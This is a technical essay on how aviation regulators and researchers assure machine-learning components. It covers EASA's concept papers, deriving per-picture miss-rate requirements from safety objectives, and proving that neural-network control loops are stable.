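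EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of the agency's newest concept paper. An assessor who can't trace an output to a rule can at least check that the input lay within the domain's declared conditions. This gives weaker assurance than tracing the output to code that explains why it is right, because it shows only that the designers intended the component to handle that input. Evidence that the component handles it correctly has to come from the data and the tests.

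Regulators can certify a system that contains machine learning only if its developers can demonstrate certain properties, and the methods for demonstrating them are still immature. EASA sponsored a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval, on three of these properties. The data must be complete and representative of the domain. The model must generalise, meaning that it performs about as well on new inputs from the domain as on the inputs used to develop it. It must also be robust, so that a small change, such as a smear on a camera lens, doesn't produce a large change in the output.

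Applicants have to choose many of the methods themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) works out one of these methods for a collision-avoidance system. It starts from a description of how operators will use the system, divides the system into functions, and uses both to derive the conditions that the learned component must handle. Otherwise, developers might define those conditions by the data they happen to have.

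### Tying the model to the safety assessment

Regulators examine the model as well as the aircraft. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions to put to applicants. Those about the model cover how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and how it verified performance, generalisation and robustness. Those about the system cover what risk the system introduces, whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the safety assessment. EASA advises authorities to consider these themes together and not as separate checklists.

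Linking the network's tests to the aircraft's safety assessment changes what developers measure. Suppose the assessment of the taxiing system finds that the aircraft leaves the taxiway if the network's position estimate is wrong by more than two metres for longer than a second. Developers can learn almost nothing from the average error about how often that happens. They need to count how often errors that large last that long, in the light and weather where they are most likely, and give that figure to the people assessing the aircraft. A network with a slightly worse average error could easily be the better choice if it makes fewer of these sustained errors.

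The safety assessment also determines how much evidence EASA wants about the model, because the learned component's assurance level depends on the harm its failure could cause. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the latest concept paper would let EASA lower the required level by one step if an applicant shows that the system makes operations safer overall. A board within the agency would decide each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

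Certification has traditionally considered what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents, so giving that credit would be a real change. A ground-collision warning that works most of the time may well save more lives than it endangers. But this benefit may not justify accepting weaker evidence about the component, because the estimate of the benefit depends on how well the component works. EASA also maintains that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". Accepting weaker evidence in exchange for the benefit is consistent with that position only if the applicant measures the benefit without relying on the missing evidence.

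### Reinforcement learning and systems without a pilot's oversight

EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 applications. Reinforcement learning matters particularly for control because it can produce the controller itself.

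Reinforcement learning also lacks the pre-existing dataset that learning assurance starts from. A supervised model learns from a dataset that exists before training, so an assessor can inspect the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the controller generates its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, and the data changes as the controller improves. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) found that AMLAS, an established method for building safety arguments about supervised models, does not directly apply. The paper adapts AMLAS into an iterative process and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without hitting anything. It also concludes that training methods with built-in safety constraints fall short of systematic assurance throughout the component's life.

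According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the new concept paper requires the scenarios used for learning to be correct, complete and representative, as it does for training data. Suitable scenarios for a learned taxiing controller would include gusts, worn paint and a wet surface. Assessors would presumably have to examine the simulator and the reward too. The controller may learn to steer violently if the reward counts only distance from the centreline, and it will have no training in crosswinds if the simulator doesn't include them.

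Accuracy helps little here, because nobody has labelled the right steering command for each state. Engineers can compare the controller with a human or another controller, but it may differ from both and still steer well. Closed-loop tests are the natural source of evidence, but they are only as good as the simulator or test track.

When a pilot watches the system, safety assessors can assume the pilot will catch some errors, although EASA warns that having a human in the loop is not enough by itself. At Level 3, the person may be remote or absent, so that assumption may not hold. One option in the concept paper is to have an independent system take over oversight, much like the runtime monitors that engineers already use with untrusted controllers.

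### How far the rules and standards have got

EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly to meet its duties under the EU's AI Act. EASA says these detailed specifications should maintain the current level of safety. *Navigating the Runway*, from the trade publisher Halldale, calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors of aviation. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to *Avionics and Testing Innovations*, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning and generative systems later.

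The concept papers therefore cover techniques that the rules do not yet cover. Proposed Issue 3 sets out EASA's thinking on controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but NPA 2025-07 has no specifications for them.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to them when it held its AI conference in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, planned for 2026 but also still to come, will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, drone traffic and aerodromes among those affected.

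Industry is also writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and its US counterpart SAE is preparing it. This process standard sets out how to develop and approve products that contain AI, and regulators could accept it as a means of compliance. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. A June 2026 workshop presentation, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), gave the end of 2026 as the planned publication date. The same two groups published a statement of concerns about AI in aviation in 2021, so the work has taken at least five years.

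### Test the behaviour, or examine the development?

Engineers disagree about how much an authority needs to know about a component's inner workings. Some argue that the rule concerns what equipment does, so an applicant should be able to verify its behaviour without examining its implementation. They reason that a lookup table, a neural network and a set of hand-written equations pose the same danger if they give the same outputs. The FAA has some sympathy for this view. It has proposed that industry write a standard for black-box validation, which tests a component solely through its inputs and outputs, but only for learned systems "where black-box strategy is adequate".

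Whether testing is adequate depends largely on the number of possible inputs. Suppose a neural network recommends an altitude based on five numbers, such as weight and air temperature, and engineers test 50 values of each. That makes 50⁵, or 312.5 million, combinations, which a computer running 100,000 a second could finish in under an hour. The network is an efficient substitute for a slow calculation, which supplies the correct answer for every test. The FAA lists this kind of network among the applications it wants to study.

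Even here, the engineers have to say something about the inputs between the tested points. If the network's output f can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input, and neighbouring test values are a distance h apart, then for any input x and its nearest tested point xᵢ:

|f(x) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ L × h / 2

Distance here means the largest difference in any single input. With 50 values, h is about 2% of each input's range. If L is 40 feet for each 1%, the recommended altitude can differ from the one at the nearest tested point by up to about 40 feet, which hardly matters for a cruising altitude. But tests alone can't establish L, because the output might jump between two tested points. Engineers have to analyse the model's weights to bound L, even in this case, which is the most favourable one for black-box testing.

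A system that takes images as input can't be tested on every possible input. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most are meaningless noise, but nobody can list all the meaningful ones. Testers have to use a sample, which is informative only if it resembles what the aircraft will encounter. To judge whether it does, an authority needs to know how the developers chose the data. EASA holds that a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

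Evidence about development is not enough on its own either, because a team can document its data carefully, follow every step of the W, and still produce a network that misreads a wet taxiway. DO-178C has the same weakness, but it and its predecessors have been in use for decades, and learning assurance does not yet have a comparable record. On balance, regulators have a strong case for requiring both kinds of evidence when a system uses a camera. For a small network with a few numerical inputs, heavy demands on the training process would probably add little to a thorough test and a bound on L.

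The FAA has worked with NASA and industry on a more general framework, the Overarching Properties, which could accommodate either view. An applicant argues that a product has three properties, in whatever way suits the technology:

- Intent: the behaviour that the designers specified is the behaviour that the aircraft needs.
- Correctness: the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions.
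- Innocuity: anything in the product beyond what the specification requires has no unacceptable effect.

Under this framework, tracing requirements to code is one way to support the argument. An applicant with a learned component could use test results, records of the data, mathematical analysis or a mixture, as long as the rigour matches the risk.

For the taxiing network, the applicant would support intent by analysing the closed loop to show that an error of up to 50 centimetres keeps the aircraft within three metres. Test accuracy is evidence of correctness, at least in the conditions that the pictures cover. Innocuity is harder to show, and the FAA considers it the largest challenge for AI. An assessor of conventional code looks for lines that no requirement calls for, but every weight in a network contributes to the wanted behaviour and perhaps to unwanted behaviour too, so there is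 no surplus part to find. The applicant might have to show that the rest of the aircraft would keep any output of the network from doing harm.

That freedom also leaves a lot to judgement. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same argument is good enough, which is less likely when both work through a list of objectives. In 2024 the FAA and its partners were still developing case studies to show how the framework works in practice.

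### What regulators have approved so far

The FAA's main example of machine learning in an aviation standard is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible collision and advise them to climb or descend. Its predecessor used rules that engineers designed around particular scenarios. The FAA says ACAS X replaced these rules with weighted risk models developed through machine learning.

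ACAS X is an awkward precedent for neural networks because its advice comes from a table that engineers can inspect. Developers built a probabilistic model of how encounters between aircraft unfold, and a computer calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in the table. The table is very large, but an engineer can look up any entry and compare it with the calculation behind it. The ACAS Xu networks that researchers often analyse are compressed approximations of such a table, and they have no individual entries to check in this way.

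Collins's altitude adviser uses a neural network only to advise a pilot. In 2024 the FAA was reviewing many other applications of machine learning. AVweb reported that EASA's September conference featured ten systems chosen from 50 entries to what the agency called its first AI Olympics, but being chosen does not mean a system is approved. Neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's September paper names a certified aircraft in which a neural network moves the controls.

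## How is an allowed level of risk turned into a requirement on the model?

Regulators limit how often an aircraft may get into a dangerous state. A machine-learning team needs a figure it can check on a test set, such as the share of signs its network may miss. Safety engineers derive that figure from the regulators' limit by working down from the harm, through the design of the system, to the network. The figure depends heavily on that design and on what the engineers assume about the network's errors.

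### Assurance cases and AMLAS

Engineers set out this reasoning in an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument starts from a hazard, such as a car running a stop sign. Engineers set a safety objective that limits how often this may happen, then derive a component requirement for what the sign detector must do to achieve that objective. They use test results to show that the detector meets the requirement. Each step needs its own justification, because a network can meet a requirement that was wrong.

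*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), provides a template for the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. It divides the work into six stages. Developers first establish the component's role and which of the system's safety requirements apply to it, then translate those into requirements on the model. The other stages cover the data, training, verification on data not used in development, and deployment on the real hardware. Each stage has a ready-made argument with blanks to fill in, in which narrower claims support a broad one and evidence supports the narrowest claims. The top level of the overall argument includes the explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers gave the component the right requirements. AMLAS doesn't check this assumption, so a car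 could be unsafe even if the AMLAS case for its detector has no faults.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking the acceptable level of risk from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from people who know the setting well. They also point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph, although each counts as one error.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to stop signs. A comparison with a careful human driver gives a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs on those miles gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. The camera captures each sign in many frames, so the frame rate and the decision logic determine how many of those frames the detector has to get right. The car's speed and brakes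 determine the distance from the sign at which the detector must achieve this. The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The paper describes these steps without doing the arithmetic, so a reader can't tell why the figure is 95% and not 90% or 99%.

Developers can end up reusing the numbers in these examples as their own requirements. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They restricted it to rural roads in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, and the case still needed 34 documents and other artefacts. They required their detector to reach an accuracy of 93%, a threshold taken from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked in simulation that this threshold worked for their car, but they did not derive it from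 a tolerable rate of collisions. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise safety metrics as one of the open questions.

### Fault trees

In aviation, engineers at least start from an agreed number, the quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of a failure condition. The International Federation of Airworthiness, citing European rules for new vertical take-off aircraft, gives one per thousand flight hours for minor failures and one per billion flight hours for catastrophic ones.

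To divide an objective among the parts of a system, engineers draw a fault tree. They put the failure condition at the top and the events that could cause it below, joined by gates. Under an OR gate, any one of the events is enough, and the probabilities roughly add if the events are rare. Under an AND gate, all the events must happen, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Suppose a cockpit alert fails if the camera, the computer or the warning light fails, with probabilities of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.0002. The total is about 0.0006. If the aircraft has two cameras and either is enough, the probability for the camera branch falls to 0.0003 × 0.0003, or about one in eleven million. That calculation is wrong if the same fog can block both cameras' view, and the FAA's guidance has a separate section on such common causes.

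Engineers normally put probabilities on hardware only, since software gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A frozen neural network is just as repeatable. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, nevertheless gives it a failure probability, on the grounds that the inputs are random even if the network is not:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × P(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. P(x) is the chance of meeting that input, and 1(x) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. If low sun affects 4% of the pictures and the network misses the sign in all of them, those pictures add 0.04 to the sum. The total therefore depends on the environment as well as the network, and it changes if the airline starts flying to airports where the sun is lower.

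### A network that looks for No Entry signs

Pai works through the whole derivation for an aircraft emergency braking system. The example is adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), with some changes to the architecture and corrections to the fault tree. While the aircraft taxis, a camera watches for the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas of an airport. A neural network processes each picture, and a simple rule combines its outputs. If the rule confirms a sign, the system alerts the crew. It can also brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

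The pilot is still supposed to see the sign, and the alert is there in case the pilot is distracted. The safety assessment therefore classes a faulty alert as minor, with an objective of 0.001 per flight hour. The fault tree includes failures of the warning system, the braking controller and other hardware, as well as of the learned component. The learned component's share for missed signs is 0.0004 per flight. Pai halves this to 0.0002 because an aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight. Pai states the result per taxi operation, which most likely means one approach to one sign, since the halving gives the chance of missing a single sign.

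The system has twelve pictures in which to recognise the sign. At the maximum taxi speed of 15.4 metres a second, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the three seconds allowed for the pilot to react and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The network must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, during which the network processes about ten pictures a second.

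### From 0.0002 to a miss rate per picture

The rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve pictures, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign when the network misses it in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in each picture, and the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

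C(12, i) is the number of ways the network can get exactly i of the twelve pictures wrong. With p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.000047. The other five terms add only 0.000003, for a total of 0.00005, a quarter of the objective. The total reaches the objective of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124, so this is the highest miss rate at which the rule still meets the objective.

Pai sets the maximum miss rate at 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network needs a recall of at least 0.9 on the test set. Missing one picture in ten matters little if the system only needs six out of twelve, though many engineers would think 0.9 a poor score for a safety system.

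### How many test pictures?

A test set gives only an estimate of the true miss rate. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far off the estimate may be:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent test samples and ε is the tolerance. If the right-hand side may be at most δ, the inequality rearranges to:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The gap between the required rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124 is 0.024. Pai takes half of it as the tolerance, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ to 0.001. Then n must be at least 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is below 11.2%, unless the measured rate is off by more than the tolerance, which has at most one chance in a thousand of happening.

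Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective. This choice is a convention, because δ measures confidence in a test, while the objective concerns how often aircraft miss signs. The sample size is also conservative, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true miss rate. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could reduce it. For a miss rate near 0.1, the approximation would give a sample size of roughly 6,800.

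The figure is too optimistic in another respect, because the pictures may not be independent. A team could collect 26,400 pictures by taking twelve on each of 2,200 approaches. If the pictures from each approach are nearly identical, the team effectively has about 2,200 samples, and the tolerance at the same confidence grows from 0.012 to 0.042. A measured miss rate of 0.1 could then mean a true rate of 0.14, which is over the limit.

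### When the misses come together

The same similarity between pictures is a more serious problem for the binomial formula because the misses on one approach tend to come in runs, as the lane estimator's failures do.

Suppose that in each approach the network either detects the sign in all twelve pictures or misses it in all twelve. With a miss rate of 0.1, the system then misses one sign in ten. That is 500 times the objective and 2,000 times the 0.00005 that the formula gives. Pai's paper does not include this calculation or the next two.

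In a milder, more realistic case, 1% of approaches take place in fog, where the network misses 80% of pictures, and it misses 9.3% in clear air. Its average miss rate is still 0.1, so it passes the requirement. But in fog the system fails to confirm the sign 98% of the time, and this alone makes the overall chance of missing a sign about 0.0098, 49 times the objective.

Even without assuming independence, the chance of missing a sign can't exceed 12p/7, because the system misses a sign only if the network misses at least seven of the twelve pictures. Guaranteeing a chance of at most 0.0002 would then require p to be below 0.00012. Assuming independence therefore relaxes the requirement on the network by a factor of about a thousand.

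Pai acknowledges that successive pictures are correlated, so the independence condition is not met, but replies that independence is used only to specify the requirements and that engineers must verify the component with real, correlated data. Pai also argues that random misses lie between a perfect network and one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from them represent the worst tolerable case. This second argument doesn't hold for a network with a fixed average miss rate, since the network in the fog example meets the requirement of 0.1 and does far worse than random misses would.

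The first argument holds, because Pai's list of requirements includes the original objective as well as the miss rate. If engineers show directly on realistic sequences that the component misses fewer than 0.0002 of signs, it no longer matters whether the misses are independent. But the safety claim then depends on the sequence test, and a recall of 0.9 becomes a design target the team uses to decide when a network is worth testing further.

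Such a test has to treat a whole approach as one trial. Engineers would run the network and the confirmation rule together on all twelve pictures from each approach, and count the approach as a failure if it had fewer than six detections. The approaches would have to cover the airports, weather and light in the operational design domain in realistic proportions. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the team would need about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

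The choice of what to count as a trial made a large difference in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which examines whether a performance target for a laser-scan detector still applies when conditions change. Most results were a clear yes or no when the researchers treated each frame as a trial, but almost none were when they used each recorded sequence instead. The paper recommends using the sequence unless someone has shown that the frames are independent.

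Developers can also write requirements about sequences of pictures. Borg and colleagues required that in 99% of sequences of five pictures, the detector should miss a pedestrian in no more than one. They also allowed a miss rate of 7% at close range. Even if misses were independent, that rate would produce two or more misses in about 4% of sequences, so the sequence requirement is harder to meet. Pai adds a limit of 0.187 on the share of misses within a window of twelve pictures, or at most two misses. A network with independent misses at exactly the permitted rate would exceed that limit in about 11% of windows. The limit therefore makes little sense as a pass mark for every window, but it could be a useful warning that misses are bunching if far more than 11% of windows exceed it.

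### The same recall can pass or fail

Even if the misses really were independent, a recall of 0.9 would not settle whether the system meets its objective. The result also depends on the confirmation rule, as the binomial formula shows:

| Detections needed to confirm a sign | Largest tolerable miss rate per picture | Chance of missing a sign if the miss rate is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 0.172 | 0.000003 |
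| 6 of 12 | 0.124 | 0.00005 |
| 7 of 12 | 0.083 | 0.0005 |

With the stricter rule in the last row, the same network falls short of the objective by a factor of 2.7. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the rule in the first row and allowed a miss rate of 0.19, based on an approximation that Pai considers poorly justified. For that rule and miss rate, the binomial formula gives about 0.0004 of signs missed, twice Pai's objective.

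Other systems combine pictures differently. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the software that remembers detected objects from one picture to the next, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Only long runs of misses are therefore dangerous for this system. If misses were independent with a rate of 0.1, the chance that any given fourteen pictures were all misses would be 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is not credible, because whatever hides a stopped car in one picture is likely to hide it in the next thirteen.

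The requirement also depends on the system's architecture. Pai's system has a single channel, so a failure anywhere in it prevents the alert. Suppose the aircraft also had a satellite-navigation map of restricted areas that failed to warn the crew in one of every hundred approaches, and that its failures were independent of the camera's. The camera channel could then miss 2% of signs instead of 0.02%. Under the rule of six in twelve, the tolerable miss rate per picture would rise to about 0.27, so a network with a recall of 0.75 would pass. When developers assign requirements to the learned component, Hawkins and colleagues advise them to account for redundancy and for any human who can step in.

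The objective depends on what the network's output is used for. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) proposed three roles for a runway sign classifier based on the same kind of network. As an aid to a pilot who stays fully in charge, the classifier needs development assurance level D. If it can also make an emergency stop that the pilot can override, it needs level C. On a drone that taxis by itself, it needs level A or B.

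The binomial formula becomes less believable as the role becomes more critical. If the objective fell from 0.0002 to one in a billion per sign, the formula would lower the tolerable miss rate only from 0.124 to about 0.02. A requirement 200,000 times stricter for the aircraft would make the network's requirement only six times stricter. Yet if one approach in a million had a sign the network could not recognise, those cases alone would exceed the objective a thousandfold. For critical functions, engineers should probably put more effort into finding such cases, or into a second channel, than into refining the average miss rate.

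### False alarms and other omissions

Pai's derivation covers only cases where there is a No Entry sign to see. It assumes that the camera works, that nothing corrupts the pictures on their way to the network, and that no other object looks like a No Entry sign. It leaves robustness to altered or abnormal pictures for later work. It also leaves out false alarms, and Pai concedes that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

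Requiring fewer detections to confirm a sign also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 5% of pictures that contain none, again independently. The chance of a false alarm in a window of twelve pictures is then 0.000011 if the rule requires six detections, and 0.00018 if it requires five. A ten-minute taxi at ten pictures a second contains 500 separate windows, so the crew would get a false alarm on about one taxi in 180 with the six-detection rule and one in 11 with the five-detection rule. An advertising board that resembles a sign would make a false alarm more likely still, because the network might report it in every picture.

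In Pai's fault tree, a malfunction of the learned component can be either a missed sign or a false alarm, but the derivation assigns the whole allowance of 0.0002 to missed signs. Assigning half of it to false alarms would lower the tolerable miss rate only slightly, to 0.111, so the chosen rate of 0.1 would still be acceptable. It would be harder to show that the component keeps false alarms within the other half.

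For automatic braking, a false alarm can be as serious as a miss. Borg and colleagues judged that missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but that the driver has a good chance of preventing the collision by braking. Unneeded emergency braking can also kill, and they judged that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. They therefore allowed false detections in no more than 0.1% of pictures and added a separate check that rejects pictures unlike the training data.

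## How can a loop with a neural network be proved stable?

When a neural network steers a car, control engineers ask whether the whole loop brings the car back to its path after a disturbance. A miss rate doesn't measure this. It suits networks that report signs or pedestrians, because each report is right or wrong. For conventional controllers, engineers can often prove that the loop does bring the car back. Researchers have extended these proofs to neural networks, mostly for small systems with known equations.

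### What stability means

An equilibrium is a state that the loop stays in unless something disturbs it, such as a car being centred in its lane and parallel to the road. In the table, x is the deviation from the equilibrium, ‖x‖ is the size of that deviation, k is again the time step and w is again the disturbance. The definition of the region of attraction follows *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), and the other definitions follow Schoellig and colleagues.

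| Term | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | A small push leads to a small deviation | ‖xₖ‖ ≤ γ(‖x₀‖) |
| Asymptotically stable | The deviation also dies away | ‖xₖ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) |
| Region of attraction | All the starting states from which the loop returns to the equilibrium | All x₀ for which xₖ → 0 |
| Input-to-state stable | A bounded disturbance causes a bounded deviation | ‖xₖ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(max ‖w‖) |

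The function γ is zero at zero and grows with its argument. The function β grows with the initial deviation and shrinks towards zero as k increases. The first two properties may hold only close to the equilibrium, so an engineer who claims them also has to say how far from it they hold.

### Lyapunov's method on a sloping road

A method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892 can prove a loop stable without simulating it from every one of its infinitely many starting points. The engineer looks for a function V of the state that, like energy, is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If every step of the loop lowers V, the state must approach the equilibrium, much as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl.

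Suppose a road slopes down from the middle to both sides, and between one picture and the next the slope carries the car outwards by a fifth of its offset x. In the same time, steering moves the car by u centimetres:

xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ

A controller that sets u = −0.7x gives xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ. Take V = x². Then:

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) = 0.25xₖ² − xₖ² = −0.75xₖ²

This is negative everywhere except at the centre, so the loop is asymptotically stable.

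Now suppose the steering can move the car by at most 10 centimetres a step. When the car is more than about 14 centimetres from the centre, the controller commands more than the steering can deliver. V still falls as long as 1.2x − 10 is less than x, which is true when x is below 50 centimetres. A car that starts 60 centimetres from the centre moves to 62, then to 64.4, and eventually out of the lane, even though it steers towards the centre at full strength throughout. The region of attraction is therefore everything within 50 centimetres of the centre.

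A level set here contains every state where V is at most some number c. With c = 1,600, it is the strip within 40 centimetres of the centre. If the car starts in the strip, V is at most 1,600, and every step lowers V, so the car stays in the strip. The strip is therefore an invariant set, which means that the system can't leave it once inside.

The argument needs V to fall everywhere in the level set. If a computer has checked only a box of states, a step might carry the state out of the box, where V is unchecked. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) find the smallest value of V in the band around the box that one step could reach, and keep only level sets below that value. A step from one of these sets out of the box would have to raise V, which the check has already ruled out.

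Wind turns the example into one of input-to-state stability. If a gust pushes the car by up to 3 centimetres a step, and the car starts within 14 centimetres of the centre, the pushes add up to at most 3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or 6 centimetres:

|xₖ| ≤ 0.5ᵏ |x₀| + 6

Countering the same gust also takes up some of the steering. A steady push of 3 centimetres leaves only 7 centimetres of steering to work against the slope, so the region from which the car returns shrinks from 50 centimetres to 35.

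### Bounding the network's response

If a neural network replaces the formula −0.7x, its correction can be written as −sx, where s may vary with the offset x. The next offset is then (1.2 − s)x, so V falls whenever s is between 0.2 and 2.2. Control engineers call this a sector condition. Any network whose output stays between the lines −0.2x and −2.2x satisfies it, whatever its weights are.

The engineer then has to show that the trained network stays in the sector. The common activation functions, the simple curves applied inside a network, have slopes between 0 and 1, so multiplying together the largest amplification of each layer gives an upper bound on the slope of the whole network, called a Lipschitz bound. This isn't enough on the sloping road, because a network that always outputs zero has a slope of zero and still lets the car drift into the ditch. An upper bound can be enough if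 the plant settles by itself, because the small-gain theorem guarantees stability when the plant's amplification times the network's is less than one.

A more refined method treats each activation as an unknown gain between 0 and 1 and searches for a single quadratic V that falls for every combination of gains. Such a proof must also cover many networks other than the trained one, so the method can easily fail even when the trained network is stable.

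Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build the bound into the network's layers and then use it to speed up a computer's check of V. Their controllers can still react strongly to small errors. For a cart that balances a pole, the bound is 84, so an error of 0.01 in the measured state could change the force by as much as 0.84 newtons. They suggest filtering the measurements to reduce the effect of noise, but a filter adds its own lag, and their proof is for the loop without one.

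### Propose, check, add the counterexample

For most systems nobody can guess V, so researchers train a second network to serve as V, alongside the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli proceed as follows:

1. Design a linear controller that works for small deviations, and train the controller network to imitate it.
2. Train the second network so that its value falls at sampled states under this controller.
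3. Train both together. Meanwhile, search for states where V rises, and add them to the training data.
4. Hand both networks to a solver, which divides the region into boxes and computes an upper limit on the change in V within each box.
5. If the limit is negative in every box, the proof is complete. Otherwise, add the solver's counterexamples to the data and return to step 3.

On a pendulum, one of their designs for V passed the solver's check in the first round in all five training runs, while another took nine rounds on average.

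A large test set can't replace the solver. Li and colleagues stopped their training before the counterexample stage and simulated the resulting controllers from random starting states. All the simulated runs for a cart and pole and for a six-state drone returned to the equilibrium, but none of the pairs of controller and V passed the search for counterexamples. A counterexample here is a state where V rises. The cart may still stay upright from such a state, but the proof fails however many simulations succeed.

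An influential early version, *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019), used a solver called dReal. According to Li and colleagues, it did not ensure that the controller gives the right command at the equilibrium, so the car or pendulum would not stay there and the guarantee is unsound. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) mentions a similar problem with a 2023 result for a six-state vertical take-off aircraft. Other researchers found an error in the implementation, and the training no longer worked once they fixed it. An authority would therefore have to examine how the applicant stated the problem to the solver, as well as the solver's answer.

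### How large a system can researchers handle?

Shi and colleagues train on whole boxes of states instead of single points, which makes the finished networks easier to check. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) build the Lyapunov function V from flat facets and check each facet separately against the exact equations of the plant. A robot arm with two joints needed 3,010 facets.

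| Work | System | States | Certified region | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | 38% of a box of ±3 metres and ±3 radians | Under 3 minutes, with training |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | Two-joint robot arm | 4 | V falls throughout a box of ±22.5° per joint | 53 minutes, with the training of V |
| Wei and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Part of a box of ±0.4 metres sideways and ±17° of tilt | 8 minutes to check that V falls |
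| Shi and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 1% of a box of ±0.75 metres and any tilt | 49 seconds, after 1.5 hours of training |
| Wei and colleagues | Four-joint robot arm | 8 | Part of a box of about ±30° per rotating joint | 9.5 hours to check that V falls |

The times come from different computers and cover different parts of the work, so they allow only a rough comparison. The small percentages are better than they look, because a six-dimensional box that spans 46% of the range of every state has only 1% of the volume. For the two-joint arm, V falls throughout the box, but a path that starts near a corner could still leave it, so only a level set of V that fits inside the box is sure to be invariant.

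The time needed to check a system depends on the size of the region as well as the number of states. Li and colleagues needed 21 hours to check the cart and pole, which has four states, but their region was about 330 times as large as the one they obtained with the method of Shi and colleagues. For a six-state drone, they proved only that one level set is invariant, which took 58 hours. For a twelve-state drone in three dimensions, they had no proof. They simulated more than a million flights from the claimed region and all returned, but in many cases a longer search found states where V rose.

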